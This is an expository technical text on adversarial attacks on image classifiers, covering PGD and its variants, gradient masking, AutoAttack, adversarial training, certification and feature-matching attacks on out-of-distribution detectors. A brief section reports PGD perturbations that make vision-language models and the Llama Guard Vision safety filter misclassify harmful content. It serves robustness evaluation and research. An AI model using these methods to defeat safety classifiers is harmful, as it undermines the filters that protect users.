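A small example shows how this can ruin an attack. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to two pixels, both of which start at 0.50, and let the classifier's score be

s = 0.10 − δ₁ − 5δ₂(0.12 − δ₁)

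The model outputs A if the score s is positive and B otherwise. The attacker wants B and uses an L∞ radius of 0.10 and sign steps of 0.05. At first, raising either pixel lowers the score. After two steps, the change is (0.10, 0.10) and the score is −0.01, so the attack has succeeded. If the attacker clips after every step, further steps don't change the image.

Without clipping, the third step takes the change to (0.15, 0.15). The effect of the second pixel reverses once δ₁ is above 0.12, so the attack starts to lower that pixel. After eight steps, the change is (0.40, −0.10) and the score is −0.44, which would be a much stronger success if the change were within the radius. Clipping it to the radius gives (0.10, −0.10), where the score is +0.01 and the classifier outputs A, because the attack moved the second pixel in a direction that helps only outside the radius.

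Leaving the allowed region can still help if the attacker returns early enough to make adjustments. Croce and Hein spend the first 30% of their steps within a radius of 3ε, the next 30% within 2ε and the last 40% within ε, projecting the image at each change of radius. They reason that the best L1 perturbations probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed region, which are slow to find from inside it but lie in the interior of a larger region. This version worked better than the one that stayed within ε throughout.

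### Penalties instead of projection

Some attacks do without a fixed radius. The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), makes the size of the change part of what it minimises:

size of δ + c · (a term that stays positive until the model gives the target label)

The constant c sets how heavily the attack weighs getting the wrong label against keeping the change small. The attack returns a distance for each image, whereas PGD returns a success or failure at one radius. An evaluator can compute robust accuracy from the distances as the fraction of images that needed a change larger than ε.

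A penalty also works for measures of size that have no simple projection formula. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses one with CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula designed to match the human eye. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes Frank–Wolfe attacks as an alternative to projected methods. Each step moves the image part of the way towards another allowed point, so the image never leaves the allowed region and needs no projection.

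It is also possible to keep the radius and penalise the attack for exceeding it. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, object that PGD computes its gradient as if no clipping will follow. The gradient may keep pushing the image out of the allowed region, and the clip keeps undoing the push, while a successful perturbation lies in some other direction. Their attack, CGD, therefore measures how far each value lies beyond its limits, which combine the radius and the pixel range. It minimises

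w · (loss for the target label) + (1 − w) · (sum of the squared overruns)

A pixel that starts at 0.98 with a radius of 0.10 has limits of 0.88 and 1.00. A value of 1.10 exceeds the upper limit by 0.10, which is squared to add 0.01 to the sum. Because of the squaring, the pull back towards the limits grows with the distance beyond them. CGD first lets the image move well outside the radius, then gradually tightens a threshold and halves w whenever the image is beyond it.

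CGD still uses clipping. After each step, Lin and colleagues copy the image, round the copy's values to the 256 levels that an image file can store, clip it to both limits and give it to the model. If the model outputs the target label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it continues from the unclipped original. Rounding can undo a PGD attack that succeeded on unrounded values.

Lin and colleagues compared CGD with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on adversarially trained models. When both used the same loss for the target label, CGD found on average 0.3–1.3% more adversarial examples and took 11–19% less time. The improvement was statistically significant in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset, model and radius. The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because CGD uses the sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs, and Lin and colleagues tuned its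 starting threshold for each model. Still, the modest gain suggests that clipping after every step makes PGD only slightly worse under an L∞ limit.

### What the radius is supposed to guarantee

All these methods take ε as given. A test of robust accuracy counts any change in the predicted label within that radius as a mistake, which is fair only if the correct label stays the same throughout the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues chose the region to capture "perceptual similarity between images", and called for better versions of that idea. The projection keeps the result within ε of the starting input, but it cannot check whether the original label still applies.

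The assumption fails when the radius is large enough. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with an L∞ radius above 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then be right more than 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues made this point about an earlier defence whose developers had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. The developers had tested it only with the fast gradient sign method, which evidently did not find the grey image.

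The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 is large but avoids this problem. A black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7, so the strokes of a digit remain brighter than the background. The L2 norm does not protect individual pixels in this way. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network was still quite accurate at an L2 radius of 4.5, but they noted that the altered digits could confuse even a person.

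Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the assumption by asking 399 people to label MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 pictures. One group saw the originals, another saw images altered to fool only a neural network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well. For the L2 and L∞ tests, the researchers made the third group's images by steering the attack towards images with a low structural similarity score, which compares their brightness, contrast and local patterns with the original's. For L0, which counts the changed pixels, one of the researchers edited the digits by hand.

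| Size of change | Accuracy on originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4–5% of pixels, on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two changes of equal size can therefore have very different effects on what people see. However, the L∞ radius of 0.1 was about three times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10, and the L2 radius of 6 was twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it might be impossible to fool people at smaller radii, although some attacks on networks would then fail too.

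Later evidence suggests that the problem persists at the radii used in benchmarks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 model that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. People also failed to classify many of the attacked images that the model got wrong, so some of its errors were on images that no longer had a clear correct label.

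No choice of radius can fully separate changes that preserve an input's label from changes that alter it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives examples of both kinds with the same L∞ size, so any L∞ radius either allows both or excludes both.

### Norms and human eyesight

A change can be plainly visible without changing the correct label. For example, a photograph of a dog with a little noise added still shows a dog. Papers on adversarial examples often make the stronger claim that people cannot see the change at all. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to radii of up to 16 on the 0–255 scale because people would see such changes only as slight noise, if they noticed them. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) also chose an L∞ radius of 16, by a majority vote of six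 election security experts who looked at physical examples of the attacks.

At half that radius, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that the change was still visible on close inspection in a minority of images. It also measured the change with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal activations on two images. The average distance was 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing the image, and 0.006 for saving it again as a high-quality JPEG.

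Conversely, a slight shift or rotation can barely alter how an image looks, yet move it much further than any L∞ radius in normal use. In a picture of a dog that Sharif and colleagues show, such a change alters at least one value by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A defence that covers only a small L∞ region offers no guarantee against it.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had participants strengthen a change to a photograph by pressing a key until they could just notice it. The analysis covered three photographs, ten kinds of change and 42 participants who had passed attention checks. If a norm matched human sight, all the just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have about the same size in that norm. For a photograph of a panda, the median L1 size of a just-noticeable change was 8,928 when the change affected 96 scattered pixels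 and 1,068,581 when it followed the fast gradient sign direction.

Another comparison shows that no Lp norm fully matches what people notice. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either at random places or around the eyes. If each value changes by the same amount in both versions, every Lp norm, including L1, L2 and L∞, gives the two changes the same size. But people needed a median change of 62 per value to notice the scattered version and 37 to notice the one around the eyes. Of the measures tested, the L3 norm, which lies between L2 and L∞, came closest to human judgement, but it still varied widely.

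Structural similarity and distances between a network's features also failed the test. For a photograph of a macaw, just-noticeable changes in the PGD direction moved the feature vector by a median of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. The PGD direction changed the network's features far more than it changed people's perception. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could return to the original at any time, which someone inspecting a suspicious image usually can't do. But *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) also concluded that the norms do not track human ratings, and tested fifteen other measures as possible replacements.

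One response is to keep a norm but change the shape of the allowed region. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) adds a limit on each pixel to L1 attacks, which otherwise put large changes into a few pixels. For one attack on an ImageNet classifier, a cap of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance, a perceptual distance computed by a neural network, by about 68%. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm with a limit on LPIPS. This brings the limit closer to human judgement, but *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* notes that all distances computed this way are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

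## What it means when the attack fails

A failed PGD attack shows only that one search, with its particular settings, did not find an altered image that changes the network's answer. Such an image may still exist within the radius, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the true figure. When an attack succeeds, it produces the altered image, so anyone can check the result.

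Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with a radius of 0.3. It classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 95.6% after a single fast gradient sign step. With PGD, the result depended on the number of steps and random starts:

| Steps | Accuracy with 1 start | Accuracy with 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The test set has 10,000 digits, so the strongest of these searches made the same network misclassify about 390 more of them than the weakest did. Results were similar for the CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% after one attack step, 50.0% after the 7 steps used in training and 45.8% after 20.

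A failed attack at one radius is also weak evidence of robustness at larger radii. Durgule trained a Fashion-MNIST network against PGD with a radius of 0.1, and its accuracy under attack was 73.0% at that radius but 8.4% at 0.2.

### When the gradient is no use

More steps and starts help only if the gradient points somewhere useful. Under gradient masking, it doesn't, although the network may still be easy to fool. The simplest cause is arithmetic. For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

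(1 − p) × (gradient of the wrong logit − gradient of the correct logit)

where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct logit leads by 2, then 1 − p is about 0.12. Multiplying both logits by 100 changes no label, because the larger logit stays larger. But the lead is now 200 and 1 − p is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

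Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so an attack using cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work, and a stronger set of attacks lowered accuracy to 40.2%. The network's developers had reported 43.2%, so their own evaluation had evidently avoided this problem.

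Some defences mask gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this can happen. A defence may include an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run is wrong for the next. Or it may pass the image through so many calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

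### Nine defences, tested again

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, under the conditions each defence's developers had set.

One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. This technique, which they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), reduced accuracy from a claimed 50% to 0% at a radius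 of 0.031, about 8/255. The accuracy of a version of the defense that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training without the encoding.

Another defence randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros before classifying it. Its developers had thought it computationally impossible to attack all the random variations. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a sample of variations at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification, and BPDA lowered its accuracy from 46% to 9%.

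The attack succeeded on only 45% of digits against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with a similar one from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues showed that some of the generator's own images could fool the classifier, so a perfect version of the defence would have failed completely. The actual defence held up better because its imperfect search for a matching image hindered the attack.

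The remaining two defences were adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, and a close variant. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the level claimed for it.

Their paper lists several signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A single step works better than many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses.
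- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.
- The attack still fails on some images when the radius is unlimited.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network passes the black-box check. It correctly classified 64.2% of seven-step PGD images made using a separately trained copy, but only 50.0% of those made using the network itself.

The evidence for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is less clear. Athalye and colleagues did not test it, because when a defence covered both MNIST and a harder dataset, they used only the harder one. Croce and Hein later found that Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients, lowered the network's accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 89.8% for the best gradient-based attack in their main tests. The network's first layer may explain why. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of its 32 filters did anything, and that these set every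 pixel below a threshold to zero. This makes the network truly insensitive to small changes in dark pixels, but it also gives those pixels a gradient of zero, even when a slightly larger change would affect the output.

### Repairing the loss and the step size

Another weakness of cross-entropy is that it can be higher for an image the classifier gets right than for one it gets wrong. Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (2023), give an example with four classes. Suppose the correct class is dog and the attacker can reach two images. The first gets probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so the attack succeeds with a loss of −ln(0.49), or about 0.71. The second gets 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the others. The classifier still answers dog, but the loss is about 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will prefer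 the second image and fail.

A margin loss avoids this. The version from Carlini and Wagner is the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. It also skips the softmax step, so its gradient doesn't fade as the classifier becomes more confident. But its value still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask this gradient too. They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

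DLR = −(correct logit − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100, or adding 10 to each, leaves the loss at −0.5.

Croce and Hein also removed the need to choose a step size. Their attack, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then. After halving, it continues from the best image so far. Each step also keeps part of the previous step's movement.

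The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks, the best version of ordinary PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% and 49.5% with the same losses, and to 48.5% with the DLR loss.

### Four attacks instead of one

AutoAttack, also from Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a targeted DLR loss on nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts toward a network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

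Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with no random component, mostly from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for every network but one, where it was 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. The individual attacks in AutoAttack sometimes failed badly. On one network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did.

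Two of the defences that collapsed show why combining attacks helps. Adversarial interpolation training had a reported accuracy under attack of 68.7% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 71.4%, which seemed to confirm this, but the targeted DLR attack reduced it to 37.5% and the full set of attacks to 36.5%. The other defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so units switch on and off abruptly as the input changes. Its reported accuracy was 52.4%. FAB, which uses gradients, did not fool the network on any image it had originally classified correctly, whereas Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.4%. All four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%.

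The targeted attacks take the most computation because they repeat the search for each wrong class. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, ESANN 2026) describes an attack that gets nearly the same result from a single search. The simplest variant computes the first gradient with cross-entropy and then switches to the DLR loss. A refined variant begins with a few steps away from the class that currently ranks tenth. On one CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while the targeted attack reached 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. Using the losses in the opposite order worked worse, which suggests that cross-entropy is useful for choosing an initial direction but not for finishing the attack.

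### Training against the attack

Adversarial training, the outer half of the min-max problem, held up in these tests, but it lowered accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network got 95.2% of them right after normal training but 87.3% after adversarial training. Robustness also takes a bigger network. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks learned only to give the same answer for every image.

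Mądry and colleagues justified the weight update with a corollary they derived from Danskin's theorem: moving the weights against the gradient of the loss at any worst-case image lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed with a counterexample that the corollary is false. It can fail when two or more perturbations produce the same maximum loss.

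Suppose that two perturbations of an image both give a loss of 1. If the defender changes two weights by a and b, the losses become

first perturbation: 1 + 2a + b
second perturbation: 1 − a + b

PGD returns the first perturbation, whose gradient is (2, 1). A step against this gradient with a step size of 0.1 sets a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises. A smaller step would still raise it, but by less. Changing b alone by −0.1 would have lowered both losses to 0.9.

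The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That doesn't follow when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, because the worst-case loss can then rise in both directions, as |x| does on either side of zero.

Danskin's Descent Direction, the alternative from Latorre and colleagues, uses several adversarial versions of each image. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, it searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example, adding one third of the first gradient to two thirds of the second gives (0, 1), which leads to the update that lowers both losses.

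Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but PGD finds many peaks of similar height, which suggests that near-ties are common, and a step of ordinary size could go wrong there too. On CIFAR-10, the new method improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable, but ordinary PGD training still gave better results on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, both standard components. Latorre and colleagues could not explain why. Cevher, a co-author of the paper, told students that the problem does not seem to matter in practice. The correction therefore invalidates a proof that adversarial training must make progress, but not the evidence that it usually does.

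### The state of the CIFAR-10 benchmark

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger attack where someone has found one. As of April 2026, its table for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255 included these results:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
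| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 36.45% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 7.40% |
| Normal training | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The table omits the network from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, for which Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack at the same radius.

AutoAttack can also fail. The measured accuracy of the k-winners-take-all defence fell from 18.5% to 7.4% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. MeanSparse, a more recent defence, had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but 73.10% once evaluators used BPDA to get around its extra operation. Another network's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial images generated on the network it was based on.

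The leading entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which used 300 million synthetic training images. It fitted curves showing how robust accuracy changes with network size, the amount and quality of synthetic data, and computing power. More of each helped, and the final network beat the previous record by about 3 points. But the curves level off below 100%, so a network of any size would still misclassify some attacked images.

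People could not recognise many of the images that fooled the leading network either, so the remaining 26% of errors overstate the room for improvement.

### Attacks on vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. PGD works on them in the same way, with the loss computed on the words of the answer. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two older open-weight models, using samples of 500 questions about photographs:

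| L∞ radius (0–255 scale) | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues concluded that Llama was less accurate but more robust because its accuracy fell by less, but the table is better evidence that the attack was weak. At a radius of 255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still got more than half the questions right. It could have guessed some answers from the question alone, and the scoring was lenient, but a strong attack should have lowered its accuracy far more. Llama also did better at a radius of 128 than at 8, although every change allowed at 8 is also allowed at 128. Sampling error of 3–4 points could account for most of that difference. Llama's low accuracy before the attack is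 another problem, since Meta had reported 75.2% on the full dataset and Fox and colleagues suspect that their own set-up caused most of the gap.

PGD can do much more harm to a model of this kind. Fox and colleagues cite a test of Llama Guard Vision, Meta's model for detecting harmful content. With a radius of 8/255, PGD raised the share of harmful content that the model misclassified from 21% to 70%.

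### Proof instead of search

Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack can break a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Certified methods try to do this by calculating limits on the network's output over the whole allowed region.

For a linear classifier, the calculation is easy. The score in the earlier example, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2, is 0.2 at the clean input. An L∞ perturbation of radius ε can lower it by at most (2 + 3)ε. When ε is 0.03, the score cannot fall below 0.05, so no perturbation within that radius can change the label.

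Networks with several layers are harder to certify, because simple methods ignore how units depend on each other. Suppose two units both equal the input x, and the score is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The score is always 0.1. But if x can range from 0.4 to 0.6, a method that treats the units separately gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3, and cannot rule out a change of label. A network can therefore fail certification even when no attack exists. If an attack has also failed, the network may or may not be safe.

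Together, a proof and an attack can confine a network's true robust accuracy to a narrow range. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a radius of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. This network was also the most robust MNIST network in their comparison.

On CIFAR-10, provable robustness has come with a much larger loss of accuracy. RobustBench lists a network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and a measured accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The leading entry has 73.71% accuracy under attack, more than twice as high, but a better attack could still lower that figure.

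## How to build an off-distribution input with an in-distribution feature

Robust accuracy covers only inputs within ε of a test image. A chest X-ray is far from any photograph of an everyday object, so even a proof of perfect robustness at 8/255 would not limit how an ImageNet classifier responds to it. The feature-matching attack from Liang and colleagues starts with such an input and gives it the features of a chosen photograph.

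The attack targets OOD detectors, many of which compute their score from the feature vector z alone. These detectors give two inputs with the same z the same score, whatever the scoring formula, so if one accepts the photograph, it also accepts the altered X-ray.

### The procedure line by line

The whole attack fits in six lines:

```
Input: in-distribution image x_in, OOD image x'_out, encoder f,
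       radius ε, step size α, number of steps N

1  ξ ← random noise of size at most ε
2  x_out ← x'_out + ξ
3  define the loss J(x_out) = ‖f(x_out) − f(x_in)‖²
4  repeat N times:
5      x_out ← clip(x_out − α · h(gradient of J at x_out))
6  return x_out
```

Lines 1 and 2 move the OOD image to a random point within the allowed radius. As in PGD, the attacker can repeat the procedure from new random points and keep the best result.

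Line 3 defines the loss as the squared straight-line distance between two feature vectors. For ResNet-18, that is the sum of 512 squared differences. The photograph x_in affects the attack only through f(x_in), which the attacker computes once and treats as a fixed list of 512 target values. The loss uses neither a label nor the layer that turns features into logits.

Line 5 takes a step against the gradient of J with respect to the input, which brings the features closer to the target. The function h turns the gradient into a step for the chosen norm, as in PGD. The clip then keeps x_out within ε of the original OOD image and within the valid pixel range. Liang and colleagues used an L2 limit in all their experiments and replaced the plain step with Adamax, a variant of the Adam optimiser.

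| | PGD | Feature-matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A clean image x that the model labels correctly | An OOD image x′out |
| Objective | Raise the loss for the correct label | Reduce the distance from f(x_out) to f(x_in) |
| Centre of the clip | x | x′out |
| What the clip should preserve | The correct label | The absence of anything in-distribution |
| Success | The model outputs a wrong label | The features match and the input is still OOD |

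A PGD attack succeeds if it produces a wrong label, but a feature match is a matter of degree, and the algorithm for building OOD inputs sets no threshold for a close enough match. It also has no way to check that its result is still OOD. Liang and colleagues write only that the clip limits the change so that the result "may be OOD".

### A worked example

Consider an encoder with three inputs and a single feature:

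f(x) = x₁ + x₂

The in-distribution input x_in = (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) has a feature value of 1.0. The OOD starting point (0.2, 0.7, 0.9) has a feature value of 0.9, and its L2 distance from x_in is √(0.7² + 0.6² + 0.7²), or about 1.16. This example omits the random noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

At the start, the loss is (0.9 − 1.0)² = 0.01. Its gradient is 2 × (0.9 − 1.0) = −0.2 for each of the first two inputs and 0 for the third, which has no effect on the feature. The attack therefore raises x₁ and x₂ by equal amounts and leaves x₃ unchanged. At (0.25, 0.75, 0.9), the feature equals 1.0. The change has a length of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07, while the distance to x_in is about 1.16.

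Clipping has no effect at a radius of 0.10, but at 0.05 it would stop the attack at about (0.235, 0.735, 0.9), where the feature is 0.97, so the match would be incomplete.

The step size limits the precision of the match, because a normalised step has the same length however small the remaining gap is. With steps of 0.04, the feature goes from 0.9 to 0.957, overshoots to 1.013, and then alternates between those two values. A step of one hundredth of the radius, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, would reduce the gap here to about 0.001.

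Clipping to a radius of 0.10 guarantees that the result stays at least 1.16 − 0.10 = 1.06 from x_in. The guarantee applies only to x_in, so the result could still move towards a different in-distribution input.

### Earlier attacks on features

Feature matching with a bounded change predates 2020. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) minimised the same squared distance, but used two natural images. The method altered a "source" photograph until its features resembled those of a "guide" photograph, with an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. It used L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that handles bounds on each variable, instead of clipping after each step.

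The attack was tested on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, with 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. In each pair, one photograph (the source) was altered to bring its features close to those of the other (the guide). Although the loss contained no class label, CaffeNet assigned 95% of the altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's. Other networks assigned 97–100% to the guide's class. On CaffeNet, 71% of the altered images also had exactly the same three nearest neighbours in feature space as their guides.

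The method was less reliable on low-resolution images and handwritten characters. For some of these, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the limit so far that traces of the guide became visible.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes another iterative attack with the same kind of loss. The attack can use any layer of the network and any target feature vector. Liang and colleagues turned feature matching into an attack on OOD detectors by starting from an OOD input.

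### Why different inputs share features

In the worked example, the third input could take any value without affecting the feature. A linear layer that has fewer outputs than inputs always has some freedom of this kind. Write the layer as z = Wx, where W is a matrix that turns M inputs into K features. A direction η is in the null space of W if Wη = 0. Moving the input in that direction leaves the features unchanged:

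W(x + η) = Wx + Wη = Wx

There are at least M − K independent directions like this. In the example, W = (1, 1, 0), and two such directions are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The attack's result is x_in plus a combination of them:

(0.25, 0.75, 0.9) = (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) − 0.65 × (1, −1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 0, 1)

If a single linear layer reduced 150,528 input numbers to 512 features, the input could change in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing those features. An attacker could add a large amount of each direction to a photograph, up to the limits of the pixel range, and turn it into what Liang and colleagues call garbage.

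This shows that matching inputs exist, but not how far the attacker must move a given OOD image to reach one. For a linear layer whose rows are independent, there is a formula for the smallest L2 change:

δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(f(x_in) − f(x′out))

In the example, WWᵀ = 2 and the gap is 0.1, so δ = (0.05, 0.05, 0). If the start were (0, 0, 0.9), the gap would be 1.0 and the smallest change would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), with length 0.71. The null space is the same in both cases, but an attacker with a radius of 0.10 would succeed from the first start and fail from the second.

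Real encoders also have nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which set negative values to zero. A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of the input space, so a long move through the null space for one region can enter another, where W is different. Liang and colleagues suggest applying the argument layer by layer. They examined PyTorch's ImageNet networks and found that most layers reduce the number of dimensions, apart from one or two near the input.

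*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) later built OOD inputs by starting from photographs, as in the null-space argument. The method lowered the loss for the correct label and reversed PGD's projection, so that whenever an image came closer to the original than a chosen distance, the projection pushed it back out. At an L2 distance of 16, a CIFAR-10 classifier kept the correct label with almost complete confidence, while volunteers got only 1 of 12 judgements right.

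A detector based on Mahalanobis distance still flagged every image, so keeping the label was not enough to keep the features normal. Borji then added that distance to the loss with a small weight. With this change, the detector flagged none of the images, and at least 99% kept their label at a distance of about 12. So in a deep network too, a photograph can turn into coloured noise while its features stay in the normal range for its class.

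### What counting can show

Liang and colleagues also give an argument that applies to any encoder that compresses its input. Each of the 150,528 numbers in an image has 256 possible values, so there are 256^150,528, or 2^1,204,224, possible images. A feature vector has 512 entries of 32 bits each, so there are at most 2^16,384 possible vectors. That is an average of at least 2^1,187,840 images per vector, so a huge number of images must share their features with others.

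That alone doesn't prove that an OOD image shares its features with an in-distribution one. An encoder could use one of its 512 features to record whether the image is OOD. Such an encoder would compress images just as much, and many X-rays would share features with each other, but none would share them with a photograph. Liang and colleagues reply that training a classifier doesn't guarantee this separation, which is true but doesn't prove that the features overlap.

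They also consider a worst case in which every OOD image maps to a random feature vector. OOD images would then almost certainly cover all possible vectors. Real encoders are more restricted. ResNet-18's features are averages of ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, so no image can produce a vector with a negative entry. This leaves only about 1 in 2^512 of the possible vectors.

Counting also doesn't show whether a match exists near a given starting image. Suppose an attacker may change each value of an X-ray by up to 3/255. Each value then has at least four options, so there are at least 2^301,056 possible images, still far more than there are feature vectors. Many of those images must have the same feature vector as another, but all of them could have features typical of X-rays.

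Some encoders come closer to this behaviour than others. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with the feature-matching loss on two ResNet-50s, one trained normally and one adversarially, and limited the L2 distance from the starting photograph. The attack got close to the normal network's target features without moving far from the photograph, but it could not do so on the adversarially trained network until the L2 limit was much larger than the one used in training. Both networks compress images by the same amount, so the amount of compression cannot explain the difference.

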